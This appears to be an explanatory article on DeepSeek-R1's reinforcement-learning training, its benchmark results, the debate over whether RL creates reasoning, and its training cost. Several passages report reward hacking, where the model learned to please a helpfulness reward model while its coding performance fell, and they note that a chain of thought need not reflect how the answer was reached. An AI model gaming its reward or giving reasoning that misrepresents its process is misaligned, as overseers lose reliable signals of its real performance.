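# DeepSeek-R1: the paper on reasoning learned by reinforcement learning, and the disputes it started

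## How R1-Zero and R1 were trained and what they scored

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. It is a reasoning model, which means that before answering, it writes out its reasoning at length in a chain of thought, where it can check a step, abandon it and try another.

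A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then adapt it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

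OpenAI presented the first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to use its chain of thought well through reinforcement learning, and it solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition with whole-number answers. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users and did not publish its training recipe.

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and released it under the MIT License, which allows commercial use. A preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), followed on 22 January. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues), appeared in Nature on 17 September 2025. DeepSeek later expanded the preprint with the Nature text and its long supplement.

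DeepSeek trained both models from the same base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no worked examples first. For R1, the released product, it alternated supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Both models learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that DeepSeek researchers had introduced in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning. For each training question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1's case, and each answer receives a reward r. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an answer did than the rest of its group:

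Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from that group's rewards alone. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question gets more weight than a common one. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing the answers. The method therefore needs questions that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

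Two further terms keep the updates under control. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time (16 for each of 512 questions), split them at random into 16 batches, and updated the model after every batch. By the later batches the model has drifted away from the version that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio ρᵢ, the probability of an answer under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. For each answer the quantity to maximize is:

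min(ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · D_KL

Clipping holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which keeps one batch from moving the model far towards a single lucky answer. In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit. A ratio of probabilities is never negative, so the lower limit of −9 has no effect and only the upper limit of 11 applies. Guo and colleagues explain that a lower ε removes the learning signal for many tokens and degrades the model, while a higher one may make training unstable.

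The Kullback–Leibler penalty, D_KL, is zero when the current model and a reference model assign an answer the same probability, and grows as their probabilities diverge. DeepSeek gave it a small weight (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slows change in the model without keeping it close to its starting point, which matters in a run of thousands of steps.

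Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, needs a second network, called the value model, to predict the final score of a partly written answer. GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average instead, so it doesn't need a value model. This saves memory and computation. DeepSeek adds that the final score is hard to predict in long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict its opening steps. PPO also applies its KL penalty to each token, which can discourage long answers.

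GRPO's advantage over PPO is largely convenience. DeepSeek compared the two on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a smaller model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its parameter λ was at the default of 0.95, but came close when λ was 1.0, which makes the final score count in full for every token. A team willing to tune PPO and with the hardware for a value model could probably have got similar results.

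### R1-Zero: rewards for correct answers and a format

DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. The prompt was a short template that described a conversation in which an assistant thinks a question through before answering, and it specified separate tags for the reasoning and the answer. It contained no advice on how to reason.

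The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one in mathematics, or whether the code passed a set of tests in programming. The format reward went to answers that put the reasoning inside its tags. Neither part measured whether the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek chose these rule-based rewards over neural reward models (networks trained to judge answers) because it had seen such models succumb to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

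DeepSeek chose questions whose answers it could check. The reasoning data contained about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to mark them.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. This is a pass@1 score, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, estimated by averaging over many samples. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the most common of several answers counted as the model's answer. These figures come from the Nature paper and the revised preprint. The first preprint reported a final score of 71.0% and the same 86.7% for the majority vote, but over 64 samples rather than the Nature version's 16.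 The lower score may come from an earlier checkpoint. Accuracy and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands throughout the run, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. They appear, for example, in the much-quoted "aha moment" passage. Accuracy improved mostly on hard problems. On the easier levels of MATH, R1-Zero quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90%.

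The gains from RL also depended on model size. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both fell into repetition as their answers lengthened. In these experiments, only models with at least 32 billion parameters gained substantially. That threshold is not firm, since in a separate run a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after RL, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

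### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English within one chain of thought, its answers were hard to read, and it did badly at writing and following instructions. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

R1's training began with a "cold start", a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a legible format. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. The examples are written in the first person because users find that more engaging. DeepSeek concedes in *DeepSeek-R1* that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says the vivid reasoning comes mainly from its own engineering. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples turned DeepSeek-V3-Base into a checkpoint called Dev1.

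The first RL stage then used R1-Zero's method and added a language-consistency reward, which was the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language stable, left mathematics performance about the same and slightly reduced coding performance. This stage produced Dev2.

DeepSeek then used the model from that RL stage to generate more training data. It sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, discarding any that mixed languages or had unreadable formatting. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. It then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on these roughly 800,000 samples to produce Dev3.

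The second RL stage ran for 1,700 steps and produced R1. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning questions and trained two reward models for everything else. One was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had ranked for helpfulness, and the other on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

Guo and colleagues report scores for every checkpoint:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
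|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese olympiad (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, contest programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing (%) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
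| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended answers (% wins) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold start made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. In Dev2, RL recovered most of that loss and barely changed instruction-following. Training on the 800,000 samples, which included software-engineering data, produced the large gain on Aider-Polyglot.

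Guo and colleagues call the last stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal. That is true of AIME but hardly of Codeforces, where the rating rose by 283 points. The largest improvement was on AlpacaEval, and the score on Arena-Hard, a similar test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. These two gains call for some caution because another language model judges both tests, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's own judging prompt to rank the response pairs for its helpfulness reward. The model had therefore been trained, to some degree, for the test.

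R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and GPQA Diamond. Training the model to reason readably and be generally useful seems to have weakened its raw problem-solving, though the loss was small compared with R1's gains elsewhere.

### Reward hacking and abandoned methods

Training with the helpfulness reward model confirmed DeepSeek's worry about neural reward models. When it went on too long, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, because the model was learning to produce whatever the reward model scored highly. DeepSeek therefore used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, and Guo and colleagues accept that scaling up pure RL remains an open challenge for tasks, such as writing, that can't be graded reliably.

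DeepSeek tried two other approaches early on and gave them up. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether an intermediate step was right, because automatic marking was unreliable and human marking was too slow to scale. Reward hacking was a problem here too, and retraining the reward model complicated the rest of the training. The reward model helped somewhat in ranking finished answers, but not enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale RL.

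The other approach was Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many possible continuations and follows the promising ones. Text allows far more continuations at each point than a board game does. When DeepSeek capped the number it would explore, the model got stuck in solutions that were only locally good. The search also relied on a value model to guide every step. AlphaGo's value model had kept improving that system, but DeepSeek could not train one good enough to do the same. The company presents both results as its own setbacks and does not claim that the methods cannot work.

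### The distilled models

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 samples, without an RL stage. Even the smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model without long reasoning.

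DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could match the distilled models through RL alone. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model this way for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. The distilled model also led on every other test, including LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, where it scored 57.2% against 40.2%.

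Copying a strong model is therefore a cheaper and better way to get a capable small model than training the small one with RL. But this comparison leaves out the cost of training the strong model, and without R1 there would have been no 800,000 samples to train on. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

### R1 and o1 in January 2025

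DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released on 17 December 2024. The scores for the finished R1 are the same in the first preprint and the revised one:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software issues (%) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
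| Aider-Polyglot (%) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (%) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 were level in mathematics and contest programming. R1's lead of 0.6 percentage points on AIME is less than a fifth of one problem on a test of thirty. o1 was ahead in graduate-level science and code editing, and well ahead in factual recall. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and copied its scores from OpenAI's reports, so nobody ran the two models under the same conditions. The copied scores match those in OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) for the tests that both list.

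A model can also score well on a public test because the questions, or discussions of them, were in its training data. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on text from as late as July 2024, months after the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but admits that this does not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 6.2 for human participants. R1's ability therefore carried over to new problems, and the claim that it nearly matched o1 in mathematics still holds.

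R1's scores depend on its long reasoning. On 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, it solved 61.8%, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers to each problem hardly improved its score, because each attempt started from scratch, even though the 16 answers together used more tokens than R1. R1 could still get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning, and repeated sampling did help it. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 90.0% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once (pass@64).

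R1 matched o1, but OpenAI had already previewed a stronger successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out. The software developer Simon Willison, who live-blogged the event, recorded a chart on which o3 scored 96.7% on AIME 2024 and o1 scored 83.3%. The o1 figure was the majority-vote score that OpenAI had published in September. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 came close to o3, according to *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models*. OpenAI now lists o1 as deprecated, and the strongest models of December 2026 are several generations ahead of both R1 and o1.

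## Did reinforcement learning create the reasoning or draw it out?

R1-Zero's reward covered only the final answer and the format, yet the model came to check its steps, drop some and try others. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) can produce strategies nobody demonstrated. *DeepSeek-R1* states that, given the right incentives, the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". Critics reply that DeepSeek-V3-Base had already picked up these habits from its training text and that RL only made them more frequent. The two sides disagree mainly about whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve in any reasonable number of attempts.

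### The "aha moment" and the count of reflective words

DeepSeek's best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squared both sides, isolated the remaining root, squared again and reached x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. Neither the prompt nor the reward required this. DeepSeek prints only part of what follows, which begins with the same squaring as before, so the passage doesn't show whether starting again helped.

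DeepSeek also points to a five- to sevenfold rise in the use of ten reflective words, which three people had chosen. The word "wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

Longer answers may explain at least part of the increase in reflective words. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and the answers became much longer. DeepSeek describes its measure as both a frequency and a count. If it is a raw count, answers that grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands would contain several times as many of these words even if the rate per token stayed the same, especially since the list includes "but" and "however".

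### Self-reflection in base models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. They gave it 500 MATH questions in R1-Zero's prompt template and checked its answers for self-reflection using a keyword search and a language model. The base model already reflected fairly often. In one answer it wrote "Aha!" before applying a trigonometric identity, and in another it wrote that it was overthinking and should try again. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. RL therefore did not create the habit of reflection in R1-Zero, though it may have made it more frequent.

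Liu and colleagues also question whether longer answers are a sign of deeper thought, as many people had believed. GRPO in its usual form divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 answers were correct, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. That is a penalty of 0.00058 per token for a 1,000-token answer, but only 0.000058 for a 10,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours the short ones.

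Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The advantage becomes simply:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean

In the example, every wrong answer now gets −0.25, and each of its tokens counts in full whatever the answer's length. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Under both, answers got longer as rewards rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited their length and made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. Only part of the growth is therefore a side effect of GRPO.

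It is unclear how far this applies to R1-Zero. The objective DeepSeek published for R1 does not divide by length, but code does not always follow the published formula. Liu and colleagues found the bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula does not contain it either.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" also found that attempts to reproduce R1-Zero can overstate what RL achieves. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when given the bare question, but only 7.9% with R1-Zero's template, which did not suit it. With suitable training questions, RL brought the model to about 40% from either starting point. The gain is therefore about 32 points over the score with the template, but only 7 over the score without it. This objection applies less to R1-Zero itself, because the template made its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, more likely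 to answer the question at all.

In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), Zeng, Huang and colleagues asked what happens when the base model lacks these habits. They trained ten base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose in all ten, and answers grew longer in nine. The researchers consider keywords a weak guide to reflection, so they had GPT-4o check the answers for behaviours such as verification and backtracking.

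Most of the Qwen2.5 models showed these behaviours before RL training, and hardly more often afterwards. In Mistral-Small-24B, however, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of answers to about 50%. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B also verified their work three to four times as often after training. Mistral-7B's longer answers were mixed-language gibberish. The Mistral-Small result is the best evidence here for DeepSeek's side, but RL may still have amplified habits the model rarely showed before. RL can reward only what a model already produces occasionally, and a habit that appears in one answer in several hundred would also register as "almost 0%".

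### The pass@k dispute

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, is a better test of whether a model has gained an ability than counting habits, which cannot settle the question. As k grows, the base model should catch up with the trained model if RL only makes existing solutions more likely, but the trained model should stay ahead if RL adds abilities.

When a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Consider an invented test with two problems:

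| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61.3% |

Both models are practically certain to solve A within 256 attempts. The base model's chance of solving B is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%, while the trained model's is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or 22.6%. RL has made the model far better for a user who asks once, but much less likely to solve B within 256 attempts.

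Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models led at small k, and the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. The table shows one run, in which they applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and held back 821 others for testing:

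| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Held-out problems, pass@1 (%) | Held-out problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that Zeng and colleagues had trained with RL solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

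A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a whole-number answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

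The evidence that RL brought no gain at k = 256 is stronger than the evidence that it caused a loss. After 150 steps, the loss on held-out problems was less than a point with GRPO, and there was no loss with three of the five other RL algorithms tested. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored higher than its base model at every k. Imitating a stronger model can therefore add solutions that the base model did not have, which fits DeepSeek's finding that distillation works better than RL for small models.

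Zeng and colleagues got the opposite result with Mistral-Small-24B. After RL, the model scored 13 to 30 points higher than its base model at every k up to 128, which they take as proof that RL does more than reorder existing answers. Yue and colleagues had tested Qwen and Llama models from the same project. The base model may explain the disagreement, since Mistral-Small almost never checked its work before training and so had more to gain.

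### Longer and better-staged training

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer RL would change the result. Going by the reported batch sizes, their 450-step run used about 460,000 sampled answers, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

The difficulty of the training problems seems to matter at least as much as the length of the run. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built models of 100 million parameters so that they could control all of the base model's training data. They pre-trained on synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, applied GRPO at various levels of difficulty, and accepted an answer only if every step was right. On problems within the pre-training range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided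 that the RL training problems needed 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pre-training range, where the base model still sometimes succeeded.

This largely reconciles the two views. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and programming, which make up much of the text that base models are trained on, so RL could add little.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RL improves small steps the model can already do, which then combine into solutions that were absent before. For example, if a problem takes 20 independent steps and the base model gets each right 60% of the time, it completes all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is below 1%. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95%, a single attempt succeeds 36% of the time. In such a case, the same change can be described as drawing out steps the base model could already do or as creating a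 solution it almost never reached.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the largest gain, on synthetic puzzles designed to need unfamiliar strategies. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters fully solved none of them in 128 attempts each. After several stages of RL, it solved them all. GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward, so the model presumably trained first on something it could partly do, and only later on complete solutions. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, unlike the base model used for R1-Zero.

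Released models show much smaller gains in the range of problems they can solve. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared twenty RL-trained models with the reasoning models they had started from, on mathematics and physics. Yang split each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Of the 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

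Yang's starting models already reasoned at length, some because they had been distilled from R1. They already had most of what R1-Zero had to acquire, so the comparison cannot rule out that R1-Zero acquired something new. The finishing effect may apply more directly to R1-Zero. It made up 82% of the change in score at tight token limits, and R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised its token limit.

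In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens in an answer produce the gain from RL. RL had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the answers, but used the RL model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model open with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the RL model's later choices.

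The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in those successful answers, so it clearly had most of the skill. But the borrowed tokens nearly doubled the length of its answers and changed the course of its reasoning. A large part of solving a problem is choosing well at a few decisive points, which the base model did not do reliably without help.

A smaller test gives some support to the same view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after RL. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. Longer training did improve reasoning modestly, but learning the answer format had a much larger effect.

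### DeepSeek's evidence about its base models

DeepSeek's disclosures about DeepSeek-V3-Base support the critics. The base model was trained on web pages and e-books that contained a lot of mathematics and code, including some answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the training data included "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". It says this lets the model generate plausible solutions, from which RL can pick out and strengthen the good ones. That is close to the critics' argument, and DeepSeek also concludes that RL unlocks a potential that pre-trained models already have.

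DeepSeek failed to get useful gains from its early models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which also suggests that RL draws out existing reasoning, though this is weaker evidence. The failure shows that a reward for correct answers is not enough without a capable base model, but a larger model might also just be better at learning new things. A model's earlier training matters as well as its size. Liu and colleagues found that RL did little for Llama-3.2-3B until they had trained it further on mathematical text.

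DeepSeek's best counter-evidence is Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero. DeepSeek chose a base model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1, to make sure it had never seen a reasoning model's output. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% on AIME 2025 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Memorization is an unlikely explanation for the 2025 result because those problems did not exist when the base model came out.

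The experiment rules out the idea that RL merely revived reasoning copied from o1. That idea was never very plausible for DeepSeek-V3-Base either, because its training text ends in July 2024, before o1 was released. The experiment doesn't answer the broader objection that RL drew out reasoning the base model had already learned from human writing. People also correct themselves in worked solutions and forum posts, and a mathematical base model is trained on many of these. DeepSeek also reports no pass@k comparison with the base model, so the 22.3% could come entirely from solutions that the base model already produced, but rarely.

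### What the written reasoning shows

Only R1-Zero's chain of thought is evidence about what RL does by itself. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 often writes "I", a habit it learned from the cold-start examples. R1's musings therefore largely reflect an editorial choice in those examples rather than spontaneous self-awareness.

The chain of thought also need not reflect how the model reached its answer, since the accuracy reward ignores the steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether the reasoning affects the answer by cutting the chain of thought short at successive points and checking whether the model's answer changes. It also tests whether a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning. Rewarding correct answers did not guarantee either property.

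R1's long reasoning clearly helps overall, as its large lead over models that answer briefly suggests, but visible signs of reflection are a poor guide to which parts of the reasoning help. When Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL, the number of backtracking words such as "wait" and "actually" fell by half, but accuracy did not change on the problems that the model finished both before and after training. A "wait" may mark a real check, or it may only be a phrase that often occurs in successful answers.

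### An experiment that would separate the positions

The direct test would compare pass@k for DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero at large k. Each model would get thousands of attempts, with the same generous token limit, at problems written after both were trained. The problems would range from easy to slightly too hard for the base model, and graders would check the steps as well as the answers. The studies above used much smaller models for their pass@k comparisons, although R1-Zero's weights are public and Liu and colleagues ran both R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base.

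If RL only drew the reasoning out, the base model should solve as many problems as R1-Zero when both get the same, practical number of attempts at each. If RL created new abilities, R1-Zero should still do better on the hardest problems, and the base model's attempts at them should lack the decisive steps. If those attempts contain all the steps but never a whole solution, that would support the account in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*.

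To find out where the self-checking habit came from, researchers would need a different experiment, because they can't remove text from a base model that has already been trained on it. They would pre-train two models on the same material, except that one model's data would leave out examples of writers checking or correcting themselves, and then give both the same RL. If the model trained without those examples still learned to check its work, RL would have created the habit.

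Zhang, Neubig and Yue ran a similar experiment with story settings instead of habits. When a setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, RL could not extend the model's skills to it. When simple examples of the setting made up 1%, RL extended those skills to problems of up to 20 operations. If habits behave like settings, RL needs some examples of a habit in the pre-training data, but a small share is enough.

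## What R1 showed about cost, chip controls and China's position

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers train on, fell by nearly 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in any company's history, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Shares in Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%.

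DeepSeek had reported spending only $5.6 million on DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December, a month before R1. The figure probably drew attention later because R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US download chart. If strong models needed so little computing power, US companies might buy fewer chips and build fewer data centres. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) said that investors had been forced to reconsider both the spending and the share prices.

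Nvidia replied that running reasoning models takes large numbers of its chips. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a US competitor of DeepSeek, called the fall in Nvidia's share price baffling in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend the savings on training better models, because better models are worth so much.

Demand for chips has since grown. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from about $35 billion in the quarter to October 2024, before the fall, to $57.0 billion a year later and $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Cheaper training may not have caused this growth, but the fear that it would shrink the market for chips was wrong.

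### The cost of training R1

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, in the supplement to the Nature paper. It counts GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had made for China to comply with the US export rules of 2022. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran 512 of them for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* prices each hour at an assumed rent of $2:

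| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total for the reasoning stage | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 2,800,000 | about $5.6 million |
| Total | about 2,950,000 | about $5.9 million |

The reasoning stage therefore made up only 5% of the total. R1-Zero was a separate model, but its cost belongs in the total because DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to build R1's first training examples.

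The $294,000 leaves out DeepSeek's trial runs with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. Its breakdown also has no entry for the long RL experiment on Qwen2.5-32B or for the six distilled models. Neither the $294,000 nor the $5.6 million includes salaries, earlier research or the purchase of the chips. Amodei values 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 H800s used for V3 would have cost about $41 million, about seven times the $5.6 million rental figure.

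### Comparisons with US laboratories

The most misleading comparison is between DeepSeek's $6 million, which covers one training run, and the billions that US companies spend in total, including on research, staff and data centres.

It is fairer to compare final training runs. Meta used about 30.8 million GPU-hours to train the largest Llama 3 model, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, and most of the difference comes from the models' design. The Llama model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, which activates only the parts of the network needed for each token, so it uses 37 billion parameters, about one-eleventh as many. The saving was real, but it came from a known design that Meta could also have chosen and that DeepSeek had developed further than others.

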